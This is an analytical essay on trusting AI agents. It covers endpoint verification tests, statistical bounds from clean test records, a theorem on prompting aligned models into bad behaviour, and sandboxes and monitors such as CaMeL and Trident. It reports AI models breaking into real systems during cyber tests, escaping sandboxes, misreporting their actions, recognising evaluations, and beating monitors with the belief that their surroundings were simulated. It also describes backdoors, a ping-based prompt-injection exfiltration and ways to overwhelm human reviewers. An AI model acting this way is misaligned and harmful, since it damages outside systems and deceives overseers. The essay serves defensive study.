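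A pass also gives little evidence about quantisation, since the legitimate configurations included 8-bit and 4-bit versions. Each test cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor. The endpoint only has to return text, but the operator needs the claimed model's weights to score that text.

### Comparing which tools a model chooses

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by comparing an endpoint's tool choices with those of a trusted endpoint. For a closed model sold through a reseller, the trusted endpoint can be the developer's own API.

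The test has 20 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, and offers several equivalent tools for each. Models persistently prefer some of these tools over others. The operator runs each task 50 times, or 1,000 queries in all, with the tools in random order. The test score is the sum of the squared differences between the two endpoints in how often they chose each tool. The software then repeatedly shuffles the endpoint labels and recalculates the score to find how large a score chance alone could produce.

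AgentProv distinguished all 630 pairs among 36 open-weight models and never flagged a model as different from itself. Wang and colleagues also gave five small models three different hidden system prompts. The models themselves were unchanged, so any alarm was false. AgentProv raised one alarm in 15 comparisons (7%), while model equality testing raised ten (67%) and the rank-based test eight (53%). Fifteen comparisons are too few to estimate the rates precisely, but the difference is large.

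This tolerance is a drawback because a hidden system prompt can greatly affect an agent. An operator who uses AgentProv should separately compare the input token count the endpoint reports with the count it should have received. Wang and colleagues did this for 75 OpenRouter endpoints and found that 44% departed from the model's official chat template.

AgentProv is also weak against partial substitution. In experiments that mixed replies from GPT-5.4 and the cheaper GPT-5.4-mini, the test passed the endpoint once the claimed model served 40% of requests. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, the figure was 50%. AgentProv is therefore a good check for a complete swap but would probably miss a host that replaces one reply in ten.

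Other tests send simpler prompts, such as a request for a random number, and compare how often each answer appears. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses 250 requests and costs less than five cents. Miao and colleagues note that the test compares behaviour, not weights, so an added search tool or a changed setting can also make an endpoint fail. Bruckner found that 10 of 34 pairs of hosts offering the same model gave answers so different that they could have come from different models.

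These tests are of little use to customers of the developer's own API, who have no independent reference to compare it against and can only watch for changes over time.

### How many queries a test needs

The number of queries a test needs depends on how often the host substitutes another model and how easily the substitute can be detected. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, derive a formula for this number for IRIS, a test that prompts endpoints for random numbers or strings. Let e be the share of replies that come from the substitute, and let q be the chance that such a reply scores above a threshold that genuine replies almost never reach.

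Each query then exposes the host with probability e × q. The chance that m queries all fail to do so is (1 − eq)^m, which is never more than exp(−eqm). To keep this below d, the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, the operator needs

m = ln(1/d) / (e × q)

For a 5% chance of missing a host that substitutes 10% of replies, half of which are revealing, this gives

ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.5) = 3.00 / 0.05 ≈ 60 queries

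The formula assumes that a single revealing reply triggers the alarm. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5% over 60 queries, genuine replies must therefore exceed the threshold no more than once in 1,200. Confirming this rate with 95% confidence would take about 3,600 genuine replies with no false alarms, though the operator can collect these once and reuse them. If genuine replies exceed the threshold more often, the operator has to compare rates instead. The number of queries needed can then grow with 1/e², so halving the substituted share can quadruple it.

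The version of IRIS that Zhang and colleagues tested on commercial models used 80 queries and was less sensitive than the example suggests. When 30% of replies came from a substitute, it detected 85% of cases on average, with a false-alarm rate of 1.7%. That average excludes 54 of the 272 model pairs, which were too similar for the test to separate well. Many of these pairs were closely related models, such as two Qwen3 models.

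The formula also implies that these tests detect fraud better than sabotage, because a host has to replace many replies to save much money, while an attacker may need to replace only one. If the host substitutes one reply in 1,000, the same calculation gives about 6,000 queries. A provider that recognises test queries can also answer them with the genuine model and treat other traffic differently, so a pass is strong evidence only about traffic the provider cannot tell apart from the test.

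### Proofs, attested hardware and statistical tests

Two other approaches can cover every reply instead of a sample. A provider could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove mathematically that a reply was computed correctly from particular weights, without revealing the weights. Attested hardware, described earlier for routers, can sign a statement of which inference software and weights a machine has loaded.

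| Method | What a pass establishes | Cost | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proof | This reply came from the weights to which the provider committed | About 13 to 44 minutes per token in systems from 2024 and 2025 | Commit to the weights and prove each reply |
| Attested hardware | The approved software and weights were running, if the hardware is sound | Suitable processors, and a review of the software | Run the model in an enclave and let customers check it |
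| Token-DiFR | The tested replies fit the claimed weights and settings closely | One pass through the operator's own copy | Accept a seed and disclose the sampling method; nothing at temperature zero |
| API-TAIL | Few of the tested replies look foreign to the claimed model | 200 requests and a few minutes of computing | Nothing, but the weights must be public |
| AgentProv | The endpoint chooses tools like a trusted endpoint | 1,000 requests, for under $1 | Nothing, but a trusted endpoint must exist |

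Zero-knowledge proofs give the strongest assurance but are far too slow for agents. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove each token from a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, proving a 300-token reply would take almost three days, and a system a thousand times faster would still take about four minutes.

Attested hardware is more practical because the model runs normally and the machine only signs a statement about it. It may be the best prospect for customers of closed models, who could verify, without seeing the weights, that the provider had not changed them. But it depends on the provider's cooperation and, as with attested routers, on sound hardware and an independent review of the software.

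Until providers offer this, statistical tests are the realistic option for most operators. For open weights, an operator can run Token-DiFR on replies from the agent's ordinary work if the host accepts seeds, or API-TAIL if the host returns only text. For a closed model bought through a reseller, AgentProv or a random-choice test can detect a complete swap. The operator should repeat the test at irregular intervals, because a host can change its model after passing.

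### The right model can still be unsafe

These methods all test whether the endpoint runs the claimed model, which is only part of model integrity. Suppose the coding agent's model has a backdoor like the file-path one described earlier, and outputs a command that downloads an attacker's script. When the operator replays the reply with Token-DiFR, the trusted copy has the same backdoor and produces the same tokens, so the score is zero. A zero-knowledge proof would also verify, and attested hardware would correctly report the approved weights.

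The result would still help an investigator, because it makes a substituted model or a tampered reply an unlikely explanation for the command. But the model would still be dangerous, even though the operator had correctly verified that the endpoint was serving it.

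## What alignment training and testing can guarantee

An operator who has verified that the right model is answering still needs a reason to trust its output. Developers offer two reasons, alignment training and testing before release. Both make harmful actions rarer, but neither guarantees that an agent will never delete the wrong folder. The word "guarantee" adds to the confusion because it can mean at least four different things.

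### Four kinds of guarantee

A proof shows that something cannot happen if the proof's assumptions hold. A statistical bound gives an upper limit on how often something happens on inputs like those tested. A safety case is a developer's reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptably low. A contractual promise commits a company to do something, or to pay if it does not.

| Kind | Example for an agent | What it leaves open |
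|---|---|---|
| Proof | The server can output only calls to tools on a list | Whether the model uses a listed tool harmfully |
| Statistical bound | At most one in 1,000 actions fails, with 95% confidence | How the agent behaves on inputs unlike the tests |
| Safety case | The developer argues that catastrophic harm is unlikely | Whether the argument overlooks something |
| Contractual promise | The provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring a model | Whether the model behaves well until then |

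Proofs work best for software with an exact specification. Nobody has proved that a large model behaves well on every prompt, partly because nobody can specify exactly what good behavior is. For example, deleting a folder called "build" is helpful if the user wants to recompile the program from scratch, but harmful if the folder holds the only copy of something.

The published commitments described earlier, such as fixed weights behind a model ID and notice before retirement, mostly concern the service, and neither sets a maximum rate of harmful tool calls. Google's risk catalogue, which is not a contract, lists an agent's unintended actions as the responsibility of the business that builds it. A promise of compensation would change who pays for a deleted database but would not prevent the deletion. An operator negotiating a contract should therefore ask which events it covers, who measures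 them and how much the provider would pay.

### What system cards and risk reports undertake

A system card describes a model and the tests its developer ran on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that testing found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, but a later search could find one. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on offline tests and on attempts by internal and external testers. This comparison could be true whether the newer model fails once in a hundred attempts or once in a million.

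System cards also cover prompt injection, which matters more for most agents. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the card for Anthropic's November models has a section on injection in agentic systems. Before relying on any injection rate, an operator needs to know whether it is a rate per attempt, whether the attackers could adjust their text after each failure, and which safeguards were on. Suppose a card gives a success rate of 0.1% per attempt. If an attacker gets 1,000 independent attempts, perhaps by planting text in a README file that many agents open, the chance of at least one success is

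1 − 0.999^1,000 ≈ 63%

A developer can sell the same model weights with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that this is still true of Fable and Mythos, so an injection or misuse rate measured on one product may not apply to the other.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes closest to a full safety case. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports the claim about severe misalignment with its experience of earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, an examination of how it trained these models, and an alignment assessment.

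This structure usefully makes the argument easier to attack, because a critic can accept seven of the claims and reject the eighth. Anthropic also lists ways the argument could fail. For example, the models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or misbehave only in contexts that are hard to find. But the section concerns catastrophic harm, and the risk of that could be low even if an agent wiped a customer's repository every week.

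Anthropic's rating has also worsened. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The September 2026 system card rates the risk of catastrophic harm as low instead of very low, because incidents during cybersecurity tests made Anthropic less certain. A safety case should change when the evidence does, so customers need to read the current version.

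### What a clean test record establishes

Suppose an agent fails each test with probability p, independently of the others. It passes all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

If an agent passes all n tests, its failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

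After 3,000 tests with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%, which still allows 1,000 failures in a million similar actions. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one in a million takes about 3 million tests with no failures. If one of n tests fails, the limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

For an agent, the test results mean different things depending on whether one test is a single model call or a whole job. If each of the 3,000 tests was a single call, the limit of 0.1% per call still allows the 26% risk per 300-call job calculated earlier. To bring the limit below 1% per job, the operator would need about 90,000 clean calls, or 300 clean jobs of 300 calls each. Both require about the same amount of computing, but testing whole jobs is better because the calculation then does not assume that the calls within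 a job are independent.

The tests also have to be independent samples of the agent's work. An operator who runs 100 tasks 30 times each has 3,000 results, but if failure depends mainly on the task, they provide little more information than 100 results would, and the limit is closer to 3% than to 0.1%. Repeats are still useful, because a model may refuse a request in one run and comply in the next. Poor scoring also raises the limit, which doubles to 6/n if the scorer recognises only half of the harmful actions.

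### When the bound stops applying

The bound applies to an average. Let D(x) be the probability that an input x turns up in the tests, and f(x) the chance that the model fails on it. The tests estimate

p = Σ D(x) f(x)

An attacker ignores D and looks for the input with the highest f. Suppose one input in a million always makes the agent upload a password file, and no other input ever does. The average failure rate is one in a million, but an attacker who knows that input succeeds every time.

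A backdoor is an extreme case of this. If the trigger never appears in the tests, n is zero for triggered inputs, and 3/n sets no limit on their failure rate. That is also why the backdoored models described earlier could score normally on benchmarks.

Changes in the agent's ordinary work can invalidate the bound even without an attacker. If 30 of the 3,000 clean tests involved impossible tasks, the limit for such tasks is about 10%. If the agent loses access to a server and most of its tasks become impossible, 10% is the relevant figure until someone restores access.

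A model can also behave differently in real work than in a test because it can tell the two apart. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos 5.2 using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts received a score meaning that the model treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. The post objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour. The objection is fair because, if the model behaves better when it recognises a test, the measured failure rate is too low, and nobody outside Anthropic can say by how much.

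### A theorem about rare behaviour

Alignment training usually makes bad behaviour less likely without eliminating it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, a prompt can always bring such behaviour back.

They describe the model's output distribution P as a mixture of an ill-behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

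P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved part before the model has read any prompt, and good training can make it tiny. But a prompt changes the shares. Text that the ill-behaved part would be more likely to write counts as evidence that this part is the one writing, so after a prompt s the odds in its favour are

α P₋(s) / ((1 − α) P₊(s))

If a typical sentence in the prompt is e^β times as probable under P₋ as under P₊, each such sentence multiplies the odds by about e^β. A small α therefore delays the attack by only a few sentences. Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to 1 (very good), and assume that the ill-behaved part's average score never exceeds some negative number γ. They prove that a prompt exists that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

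(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

With β = 5, the bottom of the range their experiments suggested, and ε = 0.1, four sentences are enough if α is one in a million. If better training reduces α to one in a billion, five are enough.

Two common precautions give only limited help. A fixed system prompt that encourages good behaviour raises the required length roughly in proportion to its own length. Generating n replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds ln(n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 sentences for 1,000 replies and β = 5.

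Wolf and colleagues tried the method on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model trained with human feedback. Nobody can extract P₋ from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy to show the unwanted behaviour and used its text as the prompt. Their estimates implied that the prompt would need about three sentences, close to what they observed. They also estimated that β was about five times larger in the trained chat model than in the pretrained one. They therefore conjecture that training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

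### How far the theorem reaches

According to the paper's abstract, the result covers any behaviour with a finite probability, but the proof also requires that the ill-behaved part of the model stay bad whatever the prompt and remain distinguishable from the well-behaved part as the text gets longer. Softmax gives every token some probability, so almost any harmful sentence has a non-zero chance of appearing, but this does not mean that a persistently ill-behaved part produces each one. If training has taught a model to stop and correct itself after a harmful sentence, the assumption that the ill-behaved part stays bad could fail for that behaviour. This is hard to check because the parts are a mathematical description, not components anyone can inspect.

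A proof that a prompt exists also doesn't tell an attacker how to find it. The Llama 2 experiment partly answers this objection, because an imperfect substitute for P₋ was good enough. However, the researchers had the model's weights and could fine-tune a copy. An attacker facing a closed model would have to build the substitute from a different model and hope that the prompts also worked on the target. The experiment also tested attitudes expressed in written statements, such as disagreeableness, in a model from 2023. Neither the experiment nor the theorem deals with tool calls, and the theorem covers only the next sentence the model writes. This last limit is less reassuring for an agent, because a destructive shell command can be shorter than a sentence.

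Perhaps the theorem's most important limit is that it concerns a model with fixed weights and no other defences. A provider can also reject a suspicious prompt before the model reads it, or block a tool call afterwards. Wolf and colleagues accept that a cap on prompt length could work in theory, and they recommend methods that control the model while it is running. But an agent has to read whole files, so a cap tight enough to exclude four hostile sentences would make the agent useless.

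The theorem gives a good reason to doubt that training can make a very rare failure impossible to trigger, though it does not establish that four sentences will defeat any current model. It is also compatible with an excellent test record, because an average failure rate of one in a billion is little guide to how a model will respond to a prompt written to cause the failure.

### Four incidents that pre-release tests did not predict

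In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and in September it published an alignment assessment of four such incidents. In each, the model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a testing partner's misconfiguration had left it on. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, as is normal in these tests. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

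Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an outside system but stopped when it identified the system as real. An early version of Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

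Anthropic first called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It changed its view after rerunning the Mythos 5 transcript from various points with edited evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and were reckless in pursuing their tasks. It did not find that they had tried to hide evidence or had any goal beyond the exercise.

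Nothing in the pre-release audit indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic had never tested the model on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that had no solution within its scope, so n in the bound was zero for these conditions.

An earlier decision also shows how a noisy test can mislead. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of them in environments that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. The version trained without them scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but the gap was within the usual variation between training runs, and employees found this version much more usable. Anthropic released it and now considers leaving out those environments a mistake. The tests were too imprecise to detect the difference, so their results did not show that the two versions were equally safe.

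Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack, but its own follow-up tests give some reason for caution. In simulated software and data engineering jobs designed to tempt models to cross a boundary, Mythos 5 tried to escape its sandbox in 59% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate case that a misconfiguration cannot explain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise, again with the cybersecurity safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

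### Evidence that training, safeguards and tests help

Newer models do better in the same situations. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In the sandbox tests, the rate fell from 59% for Mythos 5 to 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

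Some evidence also suggests that training caused part of the improvement. Anthropic took a half-trained checkpoint of Mythos 5 and continued training a copy with more alignment environments. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 is best, the severity of biased reasoning averaged 5.2 in the checkpoint, 4.1 in the released model and 2.8 in the copy. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, but the copy and the released model started from the same weights, so it is more convincing than a comparison between different models.

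Safeguards outside the model would probably have stopped much of the harm. The cybersecurity classifiers that Anthropic runs on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents the company analysed in depth. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions before the agent carries them out, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's.

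Multiplying such figures gives the remaining risk only if the monitor's miss rate holds for the attempts the model actually makes. If so, a model that attempts something harmful in 1% of jobs, with a monitor that misses 10% of attempts, leaves a risk of 0.1%. In the Mythos 5 incident, the same bad argument, that the environment was simulated, defeated both the model's alignment and one of Anthropic's monitors. The monitor would have flagged only about 1% of actions when it could read the model's written reasoning, which contained that argument. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

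Tests have also stopped a release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex in October 2026. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026, *Wall Street Journal*) reported that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but had regressed in two areas. It was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it proceeded without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release the model.

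Both faults are serious in an agent with a shell, and OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of them. This is good evidence that its tests can detect some regressions and that failing them can have consequences, but weaker evidence of how many faults the tests miss. OpenAI says that over the summer it had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, strengthened its alignment thresholds, and restarted one large training run only on 28 August. Models must now pass an alignment evaluation before OpenAI's own staff can use them.

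### An outside review of a safety case

METR, an independent evaluation group, assessed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

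The review was fairly light. It relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers changed no conclusions. These terms would be a reason to treat a favourable verdict with some suspicion, but this verdict was critical enough that the veto seems to have had little effect.

Limited capability becomes less reassuring as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reported the results of a second review, for which Anthropic had shared extensive non-public data. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the use of models to automate AI research. But it thought that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. For an ordinary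 operator, limited capability is no reassurance, because any model that can do useful work in a shell can also delete a repository.

### What an operator may infer

A good alignment record for an unmodified hosted model is evidence that harmful actions are uncommon in the kinds of work the developer tested. It is also a sensible basis for choosing between versions. Other things being equal, the sandbox results favour Mythos 5.1 over Mythos 5 for a coding agent. But the record applies only to the version and safeguards that were tested. GPT-6.1 Astra was more capable than its predecessor but less trustworthy, so an upgrade does not necessarily improve both.

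The available evidence doesn't include a failure rate for the operator's own agent. To estimate one, the operator has to run complete jobs on copies of the data, with the agent's real tools and permissions. If 300 varied jobs produce no harmful action, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence, so a company that runs 1,000 similar jobs a month could still expect up to ten harmful ones. This estimate doesn't account for attacks.

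The published record of an open-weight model does not cover modified versions of it. Fine-tuning can remove refusals, and an adapter or a quantised copy can behave in ways the original did not. The developer's own classifiers and monitors do not come with the weights. The original is still useful for the side-by-side tests described earlier, but the operator has to restart the count of clean tests after each modification, such as installing another adapter. If the original passed 3,000 tests and the modified model has passed 100, the limit for the modified model is 3%.

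## Limiting the harm a faulty model can do

An operator who cannot rule out a harmful output can still limit the damage it causes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, Nvidia, several universities and other organisations, argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules outside it. Operating systems similarly restrict programs without knowing whether their authors are honest. The same rules apply whether a bad command comes from a backdoor, a prompt injection, an unlucky sample or a router that altered the model's reply.

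### Principles from computer security

The central part of such a system is a reference monitor, a program that permits or rejects each action according to a written policy. The rules hold only if the monitor, the policy, the sandbox and the operating system all work correctly, so designers try to keep these parts small. The agent must also be unable to change them, since a coding agent that can edit its own permission settings can switch off the checks.

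Least privilege means giving the agent only the permissions its current task requires. An agent fixing auth.ts has to edit one project and run its tests, but it does not need the production database password. Complete mediation means every action goes through the monitor, including actions another service performs on the agent's behalf.

Information-flow rules govern where data may go after the agent has read it. All 11 real attacks analysed in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* broke this principle. In one, Claude Code required human approval for many commands that could send data out, but not for the network command "ping". Hidden text in a code file could make the agent read an API key and put it in the name of a server to ping. Looking up that name would send the key to the attacker.

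Separating trusted instructions from untrusted data is harder. Database software can send a command and a user's data separately, so the data never runs as a command, but a language model's prompt mixes the two. The monitor can label each piece of text by its source, but anything in the prompt may have influenced the output, so the output has to inherit every label. After a few steps nearly everything is labeled untrusted, so the labels no longer help.

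### One malicious command and four controls

Suppose the model fixing auth.ts has the download-command backdoor described earlier and outputs a command that fetches a script from an attacker's address and runs it.

If the agent uses a restricted account that can write only to the project folder and holds no credentials, the script runs under the same limits. It cannot read the developer's keys or other projects, but it can still delete everything in the folder or send the source code to the attacker.

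A network allowlist, which lets the agent reach only named addresses, blocks the download unless the attacker has published the script at one of those addresses, such as a public package registry. A permitted service can also let the agent reach addresses that aren't on the list. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had restricted its agents' direct connections during internal training and evaluation, but the agents used a shared package service to make arbitrary internet requests. Without direction from an outside attacker, they compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

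A tool-call policy checks the command before it runs. A rule that allows the model only to run the test suite, edit files within the project and install packages the project already uses would reject the download. But the model could write the same download into a test file and then run the tests, both of which the rule allows. The network allowlist would still block the connection, which is a good reason to use both controls.

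How well a policy limits harm depends heavily on how carefully it checks a command's details. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) tested four monitors on 33 harmful variants of tool calls, which used tricks such as extra email recipients and chained shell commands. A monitor that checked only the tool's name would have admitted 27. The number fell to 18 with simple checks on the arguments, to 6 with more careful checks, and to 1 with permissions tied to the user's task.

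A person asked to approve the command might well reject an unfamiliar address, but would be less likely to do so during a set-up job. A faulty model can also submit repeated requests. If a reviewer catches 90% of harmful requests, independently each time, the chance that at least one of seven gets through is 52%. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a compromised model facing a human reviewer and no monitor. The model achieved a severe action in 92.6% of episodes if the reviewer never tired, and in all episodes if the reviewer did. The simulated reviewer was based on assumptions about people's attention, not measurements of it. They propose automatically denying further requests after a fixed number. A limit of three would reduce the 52% chance in the earlier example to 27%.

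Some harm passes all four controls. Suppose the backdoor makes the model leave a subtle flaw in the password check in auth.ts. The account has permission to edit that file, the edit needs no network connection, the policy allows it, and the change looks plausible to the reviewer. A wrong answer to a question about the code would also pass all four.

In the simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised model did something unauthorised in 23% of episodes even under the strictest monitor, such as writing a false report or putting a phishing link in a permitted email. None of these actions counted as severe, and the average harm was 0.69 out of 10. But the scale rated harm by the tool used, so any false file scored 3, regardless of its contents. A flaw in login code could do more damage than a deleted project folder. Operators therefore need to review the agent's code and test its security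 before anyone deploys it, as they would with code from an unknown contributor.

### What enforcement costs in usefulness

CaMeL, a 2025 design, divides an agent's work between two models. As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, while the other reads untrusted data but cannot use tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the policy before every tool call. Untrusted text, such as a README file, therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

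Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion differ widely. Aljumaily and colleagues cite a result in which it solved 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system. In tests for *Trident* (2026), which proposes a newer design, CaMeL completed 42% and 46% of tasks with two models that completed 83% and 87% undefended. The choice of models and the tool descriptions may each explain part of the gap. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL must be given each tool's output format in advance, because it writes its program before seeing any results.

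Fixing the plan in advance also fails when the plan depends on what the agent reads, as with the request "take care of what the caterer's email asks for". Trident handles such requests with three models. The first plans the actions but never reads untrusted text. The second reads that text but has no permissions, and the third writes the task's policy from the user's request and other trusted information. A monitor with fixed rules checks everything the models output.

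The planner can see the answer to a question about the email only if the answer comes from a fixed list. Asking whether the email contains an invoice reveals one bit, and asking which of three approved vendors sent it reveals log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. The attacker can influence which of the six combinations comes back but cannot supply a bank account, because the monitor takes that from the company's own records. If the operator allows β bits of answers and σ bits of signals about whether actions succeeded, the attacker's text can select among at most

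2^(β + σ)

sequences of visible actions, with the models' random choices and the user's decisions held fixed. This bound is loose in practice. Typical runs used 19 to 26 bits of answers and 5 to 10 bits of signals, and 25 bits in total already allow about 34 million sequences. The main experiments set the limits too high to matter, so the results below come from hiding the text, enforcing the policy and asking the user.

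The table shows results with GPT-4.1 on 45 tasks, nearly all of which require the agent to plan around untrusted content. FIDES, another design, labels data by how far the agent can trust it.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | About 86% | 20.2% | 68.1% |
| CaMeL | 7.4% | 9.8% | 0% |
| FIDES, without user approval | 4.4% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
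| Trident | 60.7% | 54.2% | 4.1% if the user approves everything; 0% if the user rejects every request showing the attacker's call |

Trident therefore reduced usefulness by about 25 percentage points when there was no attack. Across four models, it cost $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 for an undefended agent. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and user approval, FIDES completed more tasks under attack than Trident (75.2% versus 64.4%), although FIDES prompted the user more often.

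Policies that make an agent less useful can also leave it less secure. According to *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), policies that are too narrow lead developers to disable the protections entirely.

### Permissions when the model itself is corrupted

Designs like these separate proposing an action from approving it, and a simple formula shows what this achieves. Suppose the proposer suggests a useful and safe action with probability p₁, and the checker judges an action correctly with probability p₂. A good action then runs with probability at least

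p₁ + p₂ − 1

With values of 95% and 99%, the formula gives 94%. If a backdoor corrupts the proposer, p₁ may fall to zero, and the formula then guarantees nothing about usefulness. A harmful action still needs the checker's approval, so safety depends entirely on the checker. High average accuracy is not enough in this case, because the corrupted model may propose exactly the actions that the checker misjudges. A correctly implemented rule against unlisted network addresses makes no such errors. But nobody can write a complete rule for "harmless", so the checker can enforce only the parts that someone has specified.

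Trident's threat model excludes attackers who alter the weights. But its guarantee that every action obeys the administrator's fixed policy does not depend on any model behaving well, so it should hold even if the planner has a backdoor. The other protections are weaker in that case. A corrupted policy-writing model could allow the agent everything the administrator's policy allows. The monitor also approves an action without asking the user if all the action's inputs are trusted, which makes sense when the danger comes from outside text but less so when it comes from the planner. An operator worried about backdoors would therefore need a strict administrator's policy.

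### Detecting a backdoor and containing it

Chu claims that a control confined to one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. Backdoors belong to the foundation layer and sandboxes to the tool layer, so this claim seems to rule out using sandboxes to protect against backdoors.

The proof is short. Let X be everything the control observes, and suppose that it raises an alarm according to a fixed rule applied to X. If the attack leaves the distribution of X unchanged, then

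P(alarm | attack) = P(alarm | no attack)

This is correct, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that the attack changes nothing the control can see. The download backdoor leaves the agent's tool calls unchanged until the trigger appears, so a monitor of tool calls cannot detect it before then. But a backdoor has to affect the tool layer to do harm through a tool. When the trigger appears, the model outputs a different command, which changes X, so the theorem no longer applies and the monitor can block the command.

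Chu accepts that the theorem does not cover attacks that span layers, but also argues that monitoring cannot tell a triggered response from normal behaviour unless someone knows the trigger. That may be true of subtly insecure code, but a network allowlist rejects the download command whether or not anyone knows the trigger. To defend against dormant backdoors, the survey recommends verified model files, audits of fine-tuning, inspection of the weights and long-term monitoring, all of which aim to keep a backdoor out or find it. It omits the sandbox, which could limit the harm from a backdoor that all four had missed.

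Containment leaves the backdoor in the model, and the next harmful action may be one that the policy permits. The operator should therefore treat a blocked command as a possible sign of a fault, stop the job and keep the log for investigation. Chu's advice to put controls at several layers remains sound.

### The case for making models more robust

Those who would rely more on the model reply that useful agents need broad permissions. A coding agent has to edit code, install packages and run programs, and an attacker would want it to do the same things. No policy can easily separate a good edit to auth.ts from a bad one, so much of the agent's safety has to come from the model.

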